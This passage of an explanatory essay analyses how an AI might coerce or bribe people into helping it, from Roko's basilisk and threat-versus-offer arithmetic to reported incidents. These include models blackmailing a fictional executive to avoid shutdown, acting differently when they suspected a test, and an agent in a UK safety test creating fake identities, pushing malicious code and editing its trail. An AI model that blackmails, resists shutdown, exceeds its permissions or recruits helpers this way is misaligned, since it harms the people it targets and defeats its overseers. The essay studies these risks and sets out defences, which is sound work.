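If *p* is 0.2, there are 100 extra helpers, worth 10,000 in total. If the AI makes a threat, it must punish 800 people and can spend up to 10,000 / 800 = 12.5 on each. If it makes an offer, it must reward 200 people and can spend up to 10,000 / 200 = 50 on each. If *p* is 0.9, the extra help is worth 80,000, so the AI can spend up to 800 on each of 100 punishments, or about 89 on each of 900 rewards.

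| Chance of helping | Value of extra help | Punishments needed | Most per punishment | Rewards needed | Most per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10,000 | 800 | 12.5 | 200 | 50 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 500 | 80 | 500 | 80 |
| 90% | 80,000 | 100 | 800 | 900 | about 89 |
| 99% | 89,000 | 10 | 8,900 | 990 | about 90 |

If punishing a person takes as many resources as rewarding one, and both persuade the same number of people, the offer uses fewer resources when fewer than half of people help, and the threat uses fewer when more than half do. The AI never gains by spending more than 90 units on a reward, because each helper is worth only 100 and a tenth of them would have helped for nothing. Punishments have no such limit, because the AI would never have to carry out a threat that everyone obeyed.

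An AI that needs only a small team should therefore prefer offers. Suppose a million people know about it, none would help unprompted, and 1,000 would help in response to either a threat or an offer. The AI would have to reward the 1,000 who helped if it made an offer, or punish the 999,000 who didn't if it made a threat. It could devote up to 100 units of resources to each reward but only about 0.1 to each punishment.

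Many people would probably do more to avoid a year of torment than to gain a year of happiness, so the AI might need to offer far more years than it would have to threaten. Emulating a person for a year should take about the same computing power whether the person is happy or in torment. In the first row of the table, the AI could use the same total computing power to give each person it rewarded four times as many years as each person it punished. If people needed more than four years of happiness to move them as much as one year of torment, the threat would take less computing power than the offer even in that case.

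Schelling also noted that promising too much is wasteful, because whoever makes the promise has to deliver the excess. An excessive threat wastes nothing if it works, because it never has to be carried out. If an AI were sure everyone would obey, threatening eternal torment would take no more resources than threatening a week of it.

If the threat might fail, the AI has a reason to moderate it. Suppose that, compared with donating, the woman would gain 1 by keeping her money and lose 9 if the AI punished her. A chance of punishment just above 10% is enough to persuade her, because at exactly 10% her expected gain from refusing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Suppose also that half of all potential donors ignore every threat, and that the AI gains 1 from each donation and loses 4 from each punishment. If it punishes everyone who refuses, it gains 0.5 per potential donor in donations and loses 2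 in punishments. If it punishes about one refuser in ten, it loses only 0.2 and comes out about 0.3 ahead.

A lottery can scale down an offer in the same way. An AI that thought an upload was too much to give in return for $20,000 could promise the woman a one-in-ten chance of an upload.

An AI could also carry out a threat against the wrong person. If its records were incomplete, it might torment someone who had secretly helped it. Under an offer, mistakenly uploading someone who hadn't earned it would be a much less serious error.

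### Which would people believe?

Once it exists, the AI would have as little reason to keep a promise as to carry out a threat. Either policy benefits the AI only if people can tell to some extent what it will really do.

Threats and promises differ, though, in how much the AI gains by not following through. The more people a promise persuades to help, the more the AI gains by breaking it. If 900 out of 1,000 people help, an AI that was bluffing about punishment would avoid carrying out 100 punishments, while one that broke its promise would avoid providing 900 uploads.

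If a person can only guess whether an AI is honest, the AI has no reason to be honest. Suppose a captive AI promises its guard half the universe for releasing it. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word, and decides that a quarter of the universe on average is a good deal. But she would make the same guess about a lying AI and release it too, so the AI can break its promise and keep the whole universe instead of half.

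A benevolent AI's promise of uploading is easier to believe because such an AI would want to give people good lives anyway, but this also makes it harder to believe that the AI would upload only its helpers. If it would upload the woman even if she kept her $20,000, she has no selfish reason to donate. The AI could give her one by committing to leave refusers dead, but it would then have to withhold a good it could easily give.

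Proving a threat can also be risky for the AI. Schelling gives the example of a country that demonstrates a secret weapon to make its threats believable, which also helps its enemy prepare a defence. Builders who could read an AI's plan to punish them could remove that plan, but they would be more likely to leave in a plan to reward them.

Even a threat includes a promise, because the woman has to believe that the AI will spare her if she donates. If she expects torment either way, she might as well keep her money. An AI willing to torture people for not donating may find it hard to convince her that it will keep that promise.

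### Whose offers should people learn to accept?

Suppose the woman would value an upload at $1 million. If an AI can predict that a reliable offer would persuade her, it has a reason to make one, and she gains a net $980,000. It likewise has a reason to threaten her if it can predict that a threat would work, and she then loses $20,000. She therefore benefits from being known as someone who accepts good offers and ignores threats, which is the policy Yudkowsky recommended to Roko.

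Courts face a similar problem with people who break the law under threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the more readily courts excuse them, the more useful threats become to criminals.

To follow this policy, the woman has to decide which proposals count as threats. As with blackmail, refusing protects her only if the AI would leave her alone once it knew she never gave in. If she would die in 2070 regardless, she gains nothing by refusing and misses the chance to be uploaded.

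This test can give a different answer from the moral baseline. Under that baseline, the slave owner's proposal is a threat. But if he would go on beating the slave every morning anyway, a reputation for refusing wouldn't prevent any of the beatings.

Offers should also provoke less opposition than threats. Suppose, as before, that an opponent does as much damage as a helper does good, and that a threat raises the chance of opposition by five percentage points and an offer by only one. If *p* is 0.2, the most the AI can spend on each punishment falls from 12.5 to 6.25, while the most it can spend on each reward falls only from 50 to 45. These numbers are invented. An offer could still make people angry, because anyone who thought the AI was dangerous would resent neighbours who helped to build it in return for a second life.

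### Using both at once

An AI could promise to upload its helpers and torment everyone else, much as some religions promise heaven and threaten hell. Philosophers call such a proposal a "throffer". By the baseline test it is a kind of threat, because torment, the outcome the recipient would like less, is worse than what they would normally face.

Adding a threat to an offer isn't always worthwhile. Suppose one person's help is worth 100 units of resources to the AI, each reward or punishment uses 10 units, and either policy alone raises the chance that a person helps from 10% to 20%. The extra help is then worth 10 units per person. The offer gains the AI 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8 units per person, because it rewards the 20% who help, and the threat gains it 10 − 0.8 × 10 = 2, because it punishes the 80% who don't. With both policies, the AI has to reward or punish everyone, which uses 10 units per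 person. If the combination raised the chance of helping to 30%, the AI would gain 20 − 10 = 10. If it raised the chance only to 25%, the AI would gain 15 − 10 = 5, which is less than it would gain from the offer alone.

Even an AI that only makes offers acquires the means to make threats, because giving an uploaded person a good life requires the same emulation and control over their experiences as tormenting them. If it showed people happy uploads to attract more helpers, they would also see that it could run unhappy ones.

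Accepting an AI's offer of uploading puts a person in much greater danger than refusing it. Before the scan, she can bargain by withholding her money. If she refuses and nobody preserves her brain, the AI could make only a poor reconstruction of her. The scan gives it a faithful copy that she can't take back. As an upload, she can't leave without the AI's permission and may not be able to die.

An uploaded woman also becomes a hostage. Her daughter, still living in an ordinary body, might ignore a threat against herself but not one against her mother. An AI that had uploaded a million people as a reward would have hostages from a million families without having threatened anyone.

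An offer can turn into a threat as a person comes to rely on what she accepted. In another of Nozick's cases, which Zimmerman discusses, a drug dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20. One day the dealer demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. Nobody owes the addict drugs, but he prefers the usual deal to having none, so Nozick counts the new demand as a threat. An upload who has lived happily for fifty years relies on her host even more. If the host now says "help me or I will switch you off", it is threatening her, even though she expected only death before it uploaded her.

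An upload whose host cuts off her power can't get by without it or switch to another supplier. This weakens a comparison the host might make between itself and an electricity company that warns it will cut off customers who don't pay. Most people wouldn't call the company's warning coercion. The philosopher Joan McGregor explains coercion in terms of bargaining power instead of baselines. In her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one by exploiting the weaker party's dependence and its own control over whether something terrible happens to her. An upload is in this weaker position from her first day, even if her host never exploits it.

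A host could also take away an upload's freedom to talk to her family, then offer it back as a reward. Zimmerman thinks a dictator coerces his subjects if he removes their civil rights and then returns them gradually in exchange for favours. Each exchange looks like an offer only because he has already made their situation worse.

Finally, an AI might present a threat as protection. "Hostile AIs will torment people like you, but I will shield you if you help me" is a genuine offer if the danger is real and the AI had no part in creating it. Zimmerman describes a man who secretly removes the life jacket from a boat because he knows the passenger can't swim. When the boat capsizes, he offers to rescue the passenger in return for his life savings. Zimmerman thinks this offer is coercive, even though the man didn't push anyone into the water. An AI that had sabotaged other defences against hostile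 AIs would be acting in much the same way, and the woman couldn't easily find out.

### What would make an upload offer safe?

A small chance of torment could outweigh a large chance of a good life. Suppose the woman thinks the torment would be 1,000 times as bad as the good life would be good. Even if the upload were free, she should accept it only if she thought the chance of torment was below about one in 1,000. She would need strong guarantees to be that confident.

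Thomas Hobbes pointed out in the seventeenth century that when a contract requires one side to act first, that side has no assurance that the other will keep its word. His solution was a government strong enough to punish people who break their promises. The woman would have to pay decades before the AI uploaded her, and by then there might be no government strong enough to punish the AI.

A more powerful enforcer could recreate the same danger. John Locke warned that people are worse off at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than at the mercy of 100,000 separate men. His warning suggests dividing control over uploads. One institution could store the scan, a second could run the computers and a third could inspect them. The upload could have a private line to people outside and a switch to end her emulation.

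These protections might work against a company or a fairly weak AI. A superintelligence would probably find ways around them, most obviously by keeping a secret copy. Inspectors could talk to a happy upload every week while her host tormented another copy of her on a computer they didn't know about. Her switch would stop only the emulation she controlled. Even an honest host would struggle to prove it had kept no copies.

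The best guarantee would be an AI that had no wish to mistreat her, whatever she had done. But if builders understood an AI well enough to confirm that it would honour a complicated bargain, they could probably build one that treated people well without any bargain. She could then accept the offer safely, but would no longer need to give anything in return. If she can't get a guarantee she trusts, she can decline the scan and be no worse off than she expected.

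### Rewards without punishment

Some writers have tried to keep simulated rewards and leave out the torment. In the Slate Star Codex essay with the coin toss, published on 1 April 2018, the blogger Scott Alexander argued half-seriously for something like God. He imagined superintelligences in different universes working out that the others must exist and bargaining with them acausally. To avoid haggling over every exchange, they would merge their goals. For example, if an AI that wanted paperclips had a 60% chance of winning a war against one that wanted thumbtacks, both might adopt a 60–40 mixture of the two goals.

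Alexander suggested that if superintelligences everywhere did this, they would form a single entity that tried to satisfy everyone's goals at once. He identified this entity with the moral law. It couldn't reach into our universe, but it could simulate a thousand copies of a person at the moment of her death and let them live on somewhere better. People who foresaw this might behave well in the hope of that afterlife.

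Alexander compared his idea to the basilisk, with the difference that his entity asks people only to be good. The afterlife is an offer to someone who expects death to be the end. He ended by suggesting that the entity might also discourage people from breaking its rules, so his idea still includes some punishment.

The argument has several weak points. Merging the goals of every superintelligence would include the goals of cruel ones, and nothing guarantees that the mixture would resemble morality. Alexander also considered the idea that running a thousand copies of a dying woman would move about 99.9% of her consciousness into the simulation. One reader objected that, by this reasoning, creating a perfect replica on the Moon of someone on Earth would instantly make the original half as conscious.

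His afterlife also has the same credibility problem as other promises, because people who had only read about the entity would behave just as well if it never rewarded anyone. But someone who is good in the hope of a reward loses little if the entity doesn't exist, since she already had reasons to be good, whereas Roko's donor would have lost all her disposable income.

A later debate on LessWrong reversed the roles, with humans making the offer and an AI deciding whether to accept. It concerned an AI that has taken over the world and has no use for people. In other branches of the many-worlds multiverse, humans might have built a safe AI. They could simulate AIs that believe they have just taken over, and give any that left the simulated humans one planet ten real planets to use as it liked. An AI that had really taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might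 spare humanity too.

Suppose humans succeed in half of the branches and run two simulations for each success. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that can't tell which kind it is in should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in a simulation. If it spares a planet, it can expect to gain (2/3) × 10 − (1/3) × 1, or about 6.3 planets.

A critic replied that the humans wouldn't know which AI to reward. If a million designs were equally likely to have taken over, offering ten planets to each would require ten million planets. The proposer answered that the simulated AIs needn't match the real one. An AI that wants paperclips and another that wants corkscrews could both accept the offer, as long as neither knows which of them is simulated. The critic thought a real AI could work out that it was probably real, because that was a much simpler explanation of what it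 saw. They still disagreed enough to discuss letting judges decide, with $100 at stake.

The critic also questioned whether the proposal was really an offer. An AI that cared only about real planets could treat it as one. But an AI that cared about the experiences of all its copies might prefer not to have been simulated, and nobody would have simulated it if they had expected it to refuse. It could therefore treat the simulations as a threat and ignore them. The simulations also raise an ethical problem, because a convincing one might have to include conscious people living through the takeover.

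The humans would also have to keep their side of the deal after they were already safe, when doing so could no longer help anyone in the other branches. The AI would have to predict whether they would. That is still difficult, but a superintelligence is much better placed to predict humans than Roko's donors were to predict a superintelligence.

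## Could an AI win human helpers with such threats?

Roko's AI had to influence people before anyone built it, but an AI that already exists could send them a message. Suppose it asks a woman to copy its program onto computers that its owners don't control, and threatens to torment a simulated copy of her if she refuses. She can understand what the AI wants and why her answer matters to it without knowing any decision theory.

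### What changes once the AI exists?

An AI in this position could set a deadline, check whether its target had obeyed and then make another demand. It could also punish one person and let others see the punishment. Unlike Roko's AI, it would then have a reason to carry out its threats, because later targets could learn from its treatment of earlier ones.

| What the AI has to do | AI that nobody has built yet | AI that can talk to people |
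|---|---|---|
| State its terms | People must guess them | Easy |
| Check who obeyed | From records, decades later | Easy if it can watch them |
| Show that it carries out threats | Impossible | Possible, by punishing someone publicly |
| Prove that a copy exists and can suffer | Impossible | Very hard |
| Convince people that obeying will protect them | Very hard | Still hard |

Nobody can yet copy a human brain, so the woman would have good reason to doubt that the copy existed. The AI could show her a video of someone who looked and talked like her, but it could make the video without copying her brain. Even proof that the AI was running an enormous program wouldn't show that the program could feel pain.

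Frightened people don't always wait for proof, though. In 2023 an Arizona mother, Jennifer DeStefano, answered a call and heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter crying for help. A man demanded $1 million, then $50,000. DeStefano believed the voice was her daughter's and was discussing payment when she learned that the girl was safe. She later said scammers had cloned the voice with AI. The woman threatened with the punishment of a simulated copy has no one she can call to check on it.

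She would also have to believe that obeying would help. Suppose she thinks the chance of torment is 60% if she refuses and 50% if she obeys, since the AI might keep the copy and make another demand. Obeying would then lower the risk by only ten percentage points. Each new demand would make the AI's earlier assurances less believable.

### Have AI systems threatened people?

AI models have made threats in experiments. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which AI models choose harmful acts on their own to achieve a goal or avoid replacement. The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, a model controls the email system of a fictional company. It reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and plans to shut it down at 5 p.m.

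VentureBeat quotes a message in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to tell Johnson's wife and the board. The message ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, calls DeepSeek's rate the lowest, but VentureBeat reports rates of 65% to 96% for leading models.

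Nolan reports that the researchers deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that they acknowledged a real workplace would usually offer alternatives. They had also encouraged Claude Opus 4 to think about the long-term consequences of its actions. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, according to VentureBeat. The researchers said they had not seen such behaviour in real use.

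Claude used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it concluded it was being tested. Models may behave better when they suspect a test, but the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else in the model's reasoning could have influenced both its conclusion and its choice.

Johnson was fictional, so the experiment measured how often models made threats, not how often people gave in to them. The models threatened to reveal a secret rather than to harm simulated copies of people, so they did not need to prove that a copy existed or could suffer.

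Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the same test. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in very similar situations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but adding the ethical reasoning behind each choice to the examples reduced it to 3%. However, Anthropic says its checks can't rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action.

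Outside researchers got a similar result in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario with several companies' models. The models refused or hedged, and some of the hedges appear to be refusals that ran out of space. But both scenarios had been public for some time, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, and the paper calls for harder, less public tests. The failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) were of other kinds, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

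Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*. The popular version of the basilisk is such a story, although nobody has shown that it influenced any model.

### The software maintainer

An AI agent put pressure on a real person in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19.

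In the most serious case, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities. One account claimed to have checked the code and found nothing harmful, and another thanked it for the independent review. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look innocent. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it.

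AISI says the agent used the accounts to "pressure" the maintainer. The published descriptions include invented endorsements but no threat to harm anyone. The agent was trying to complete the exercise, and it had no simulated copies of anyone to use as hostages. AISI cautioned that a few events under unusual conditions can't show how common such behaviour is.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident and found that the model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce how often it attacked, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting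 real people*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the most serious run from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. The difference suggests that training strongly affects what a model does in the same situation.

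### Can an AI persuade people without threats?

An AI may be able to win some human help by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The researchers, most of them from AISI and the University of Oxford, first measured how far each persuader shifted people's agreement with a political position, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

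| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

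In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither detectably affected a new donation decision. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on political attitudes had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

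The experiments suggest that an AI could win small favours without frightening anyone, and could ask again when the effect wore off. But no AI had chosen the causes, the charity was respectable, and nobody could give more than £1. Twenty-one pence is also far less than the $20,000 in the earlier examples, and much less to ask of someone than a crime.

### People who acted for a chatbot

Some people have done much more for a chatbot's persona, the character it presents in conversation. In September 2025, CNN described a man from New York State, identified as James, who had come to believe ChatGPT was conscious. He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer system meant to free it and followed ChatGPT's instructions for setting the system up. He began to doubt the project after reading about another man's delusions involving ChatGPT.

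The same month, the LessWrong user Adele Lopez published "The Rise of Parasitic AI", about people who spread chatbot personas from their own conversations. They posted manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and shared prompts meant to bring a persona back in other people's chats. Lopez collected her cases from public posts, so they show that the activity existed but not how common it was. It is also hard to know whose wishes these people were serving, because a chatbot can produce a pleading character in response to a user's own hopes.

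A lawsuit filed in March 2026 describes the closest case to an offer of uploading. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, believed that Google's Gemini was conscious and was his wife. According to his father's complaint, Gemini sent him armed to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, but no truck came, and Gemini later told him he could join it by leaving his body. He killed himself in October 2025. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The complaint's claims are allegations, and his state of mind may have made him unusually vulnerable.

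In these cases, attachment seems to have mattered more than fear of the AI. James wanted to free a being he believed was trapped, and Gavalas hoped to be with someone he loved. People who were afraid were often afraid for the persona. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Threats against a persona can therefore be used to pressure users who love it, and such threats don't require copying a human brain.

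Perhaps few users are this attached, but popular chatbots have many users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, so that would be about 1.2 million people. Most of them would presumably refuse to do anything dangerous, but an AI might need only a few helpers.

### Has the basilisk recruited anyone?

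A search of news coverage and LessWrong discussions found no named person who went to work on AI because they feared the basilisk. It did find jokes, the fictional Gilfoyle, and survey respondents who worried about the basilisk and gave money to MIRI, though they probably donated for other reasons. LaSota's fear of hostile AIs gave her no reason to help build one.

Roko's basilisk has been famous since 2014, and AI researchers have often explained in public why they entered the field. If many of them had entered it because of the basilisk, at least one would probably have said so, even if others kept the motive secret out of embarrassment.

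### Would frightened helpers be any use?

Fear makes some people obey. Criminals who threaten to publish sexual images often get money from their victims, who may keep quiet because reporting the crime would mean revealing the images. A threat against a simulated copy involves no shameful secret, so the woman can show the message to the police or to the company that runs the AI.

Threats also work better for some jobs than for others. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that punishment can extract hard physical effort but is much less suited to work that requires care. Frightened workers make mistakes, and resentful ones can do damage that a supervisor won't notice. Prisoners whom the Nazis forced to build V-2 rockets sabotaged some of them, even though the guards hanged people they suspected of sabotage. Someone writing software for an AI she hates would also have plenty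 of opportunities to sabotage her work.

The risk of exposure grows with the number of helpers. Suppose an AI has 20 helpers acting under threat, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If they helped willingly and each had only a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance would be about 18%. Willing helpers can also be indiscreet, like the people who posted manifestos for their chatbots.

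A superintelligence could reduce these risks by watching its helpers and checking their work. It could also choose isolated people and ask for one small act that looked harmless. An AI that companies can still retrain has much more to lose if a helper reports it. After seeing blackmail in its experiments, Anthropic changed how it trained Claude. If a model threatened a real employee, its developer would have an even stronger reason to change it or shut it down.

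### How could people protect themselves?

One defence is to be known for refusing to give in to threats. As with blackmail, this works only if the AI expects people to refuse and changes its plans as a result. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms face the same problem. In a 2018 review for the research organisation RAND, Brian Jenkins found little evidence that the American no-ransom policy deterred kidnappers. An AI that could easily contact a million people would still find 1,000 helpers if 99.9% of them refused.

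Organisations can make each person less useful to the AI by requiring two people to approve any dangerous action. If one employee in 1,000 would give in, the chance that both people in a randomly chosen pair would give in is one in a million. The AI might target particular pairs, so organisations would also need to let people report a threat without being punished for having briefly obeyed it.

The researcher Tobias Baumann has promoted the worthless-token defence mentioned earlier, which he calls a surrogate goal, for AIs that negotiate on people's behalf. Such an AI might, for example, care as much about stopping anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across as about preventing torture. A blackmailer would then have a reason to threaten to make the sphere instead, if that were cheaper than simulating torture.

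Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). In their model, people send representatives to play a game for them and can change the representatives' instructions. Suppose two people each lose 10 whenever their representatives fight. They could replace the fight with a harmless contest and tell the representatives to treat it as a loss of 10. If the representatives would have fought one time in five, each person loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 less on average. The two people don't need to know how often a fight would happen, but they must be able to assume that the representatives will play the new game just as they would have played the old one.

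This assumption is also the main weakness of surrogate goals. If the AI gave in to threats about spheres less readily than to threats of torture, the blackmailer would go back to threatening torture. If it gave in more readily, its owners would pay more often. A blackmailer who enjoyed causing pain wouldn't accept the substitute. The woman threatened with a simulated copy also couldn't just decide to care about platinum spheres, so she would need a trustworthy AI to negotiate for her.

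The law could protect emulations. In 2014 the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposed treating an emulation as having the same mental properties as the original, unless there was evidence that it didn't. A legislature could apply this by banning the torture of emulations and allowing inspectors to check large data centres. Existing law offers emulations little protection. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't cover dead people, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. A court might apply those laws to emulations.

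Such laws could restrain companies and human criminals, but probably not a superintelligence that had escaped human control. They might even make threats more frightening, since people who see emulations as persons would care more about what happened to the emulations. Controls on brain scans would work earlier, before a copy exists, because an AI needs a scan to make a faithful copy of someone. A right to have one's scan destroyed would help as long as nobody had already stolen the scan.
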